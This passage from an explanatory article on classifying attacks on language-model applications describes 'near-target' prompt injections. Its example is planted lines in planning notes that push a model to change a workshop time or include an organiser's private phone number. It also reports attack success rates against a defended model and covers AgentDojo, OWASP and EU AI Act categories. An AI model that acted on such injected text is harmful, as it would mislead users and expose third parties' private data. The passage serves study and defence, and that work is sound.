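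In their example, a user asks for a workshop announcement based on planning notes. A conventional attacker adds a line to the notes telling the model to print "HACKED". A near-target attacker asks for the same announcement, but with the starting time changed from 10 to 11 a.m. or the organiser's private phone number included.

Gong and colleagues found a larger gap on language tasks such as answering questions about documents, where each attack had three tries. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, fixed-target attacks succeeded in 3.2% of cases. Near-target attacks succeeded in 36.7% of cases when they sought an incorrect answer and 18.4% when they sought a harmful one.

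Near-target attacks also make it harder to separate the attacker's success from the user's. In AgentDojo, a tester can check the two independently because the attackers want actions unrelated to the user's task. With the altered announcement, the wrong starting time is both the attacker's success and the user's loss. With the phone number, however, the announcement could be correct in every other respect, and the main harm would be to the organiser's privacy.

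The number of attempts matters when comparing attack success rates. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts a case as a success if any one of N attempts works. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three works is about 14%. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a small model for agents, uses a variant of AgentDojo in which another language model rewrites each attack up to six times. It reports both attack success and utility under attack, so readers can check whether an agent that resists attacks also completes its tasks.

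### Grouping by weakness and by legal duty

A developer building defences may prefer to group attacks by the weakness they exploit. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition has a category called "unbounded consumption", for applications that let users run excessive and uncontrolled queries. The results can include denial of service, financial loss and model theft. An earlier edition listed denial of service and model theft separately.

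This category groups an availability attack with a confidentiality attack, although Papernot and colleagues place the two in different pairs. The grouping makes sense for a developer because query limits can hinder both attacks.

The two problems only partly overlap, though. A cap does little against a single very slow request, and Carlini and colleagues showed that stealing part of a model can use few resources. OWASP also recommends limiting the probabilities an application reveals, which hinders copying but doesn't save computation.

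Legislators, by contrast, group attacks to specify what a company must guard against. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their defences must address data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, "confidentiality attacks" and model flaws. This list mixes methods with a goal, which matters less in a law than in a taxonomy. A broad term such as "confidentiality attacks" can also cover methods invented after the law was written.

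The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues puts model extraction under privacy, while Article 15 of the Act lists confidentiality attacks and has no separate entry for privacy attacks. One of the Act's recitals gives membership inference as an example of an attack on a trained model, so "confidentiality attacks" presumably covers it. Other EU law, especially the General Data Protection Regulation, protects the people the data describe.

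Denial of service is not on the list either, but the article also requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance". A resource attack that slows the system arguably alters its performance. The requirement less clearly covers a jailbreak by a paying customer, who changes how the system behaves but is authorised to use it and may not count as a third party.

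Companies have some time before these questions have legal consequences. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).
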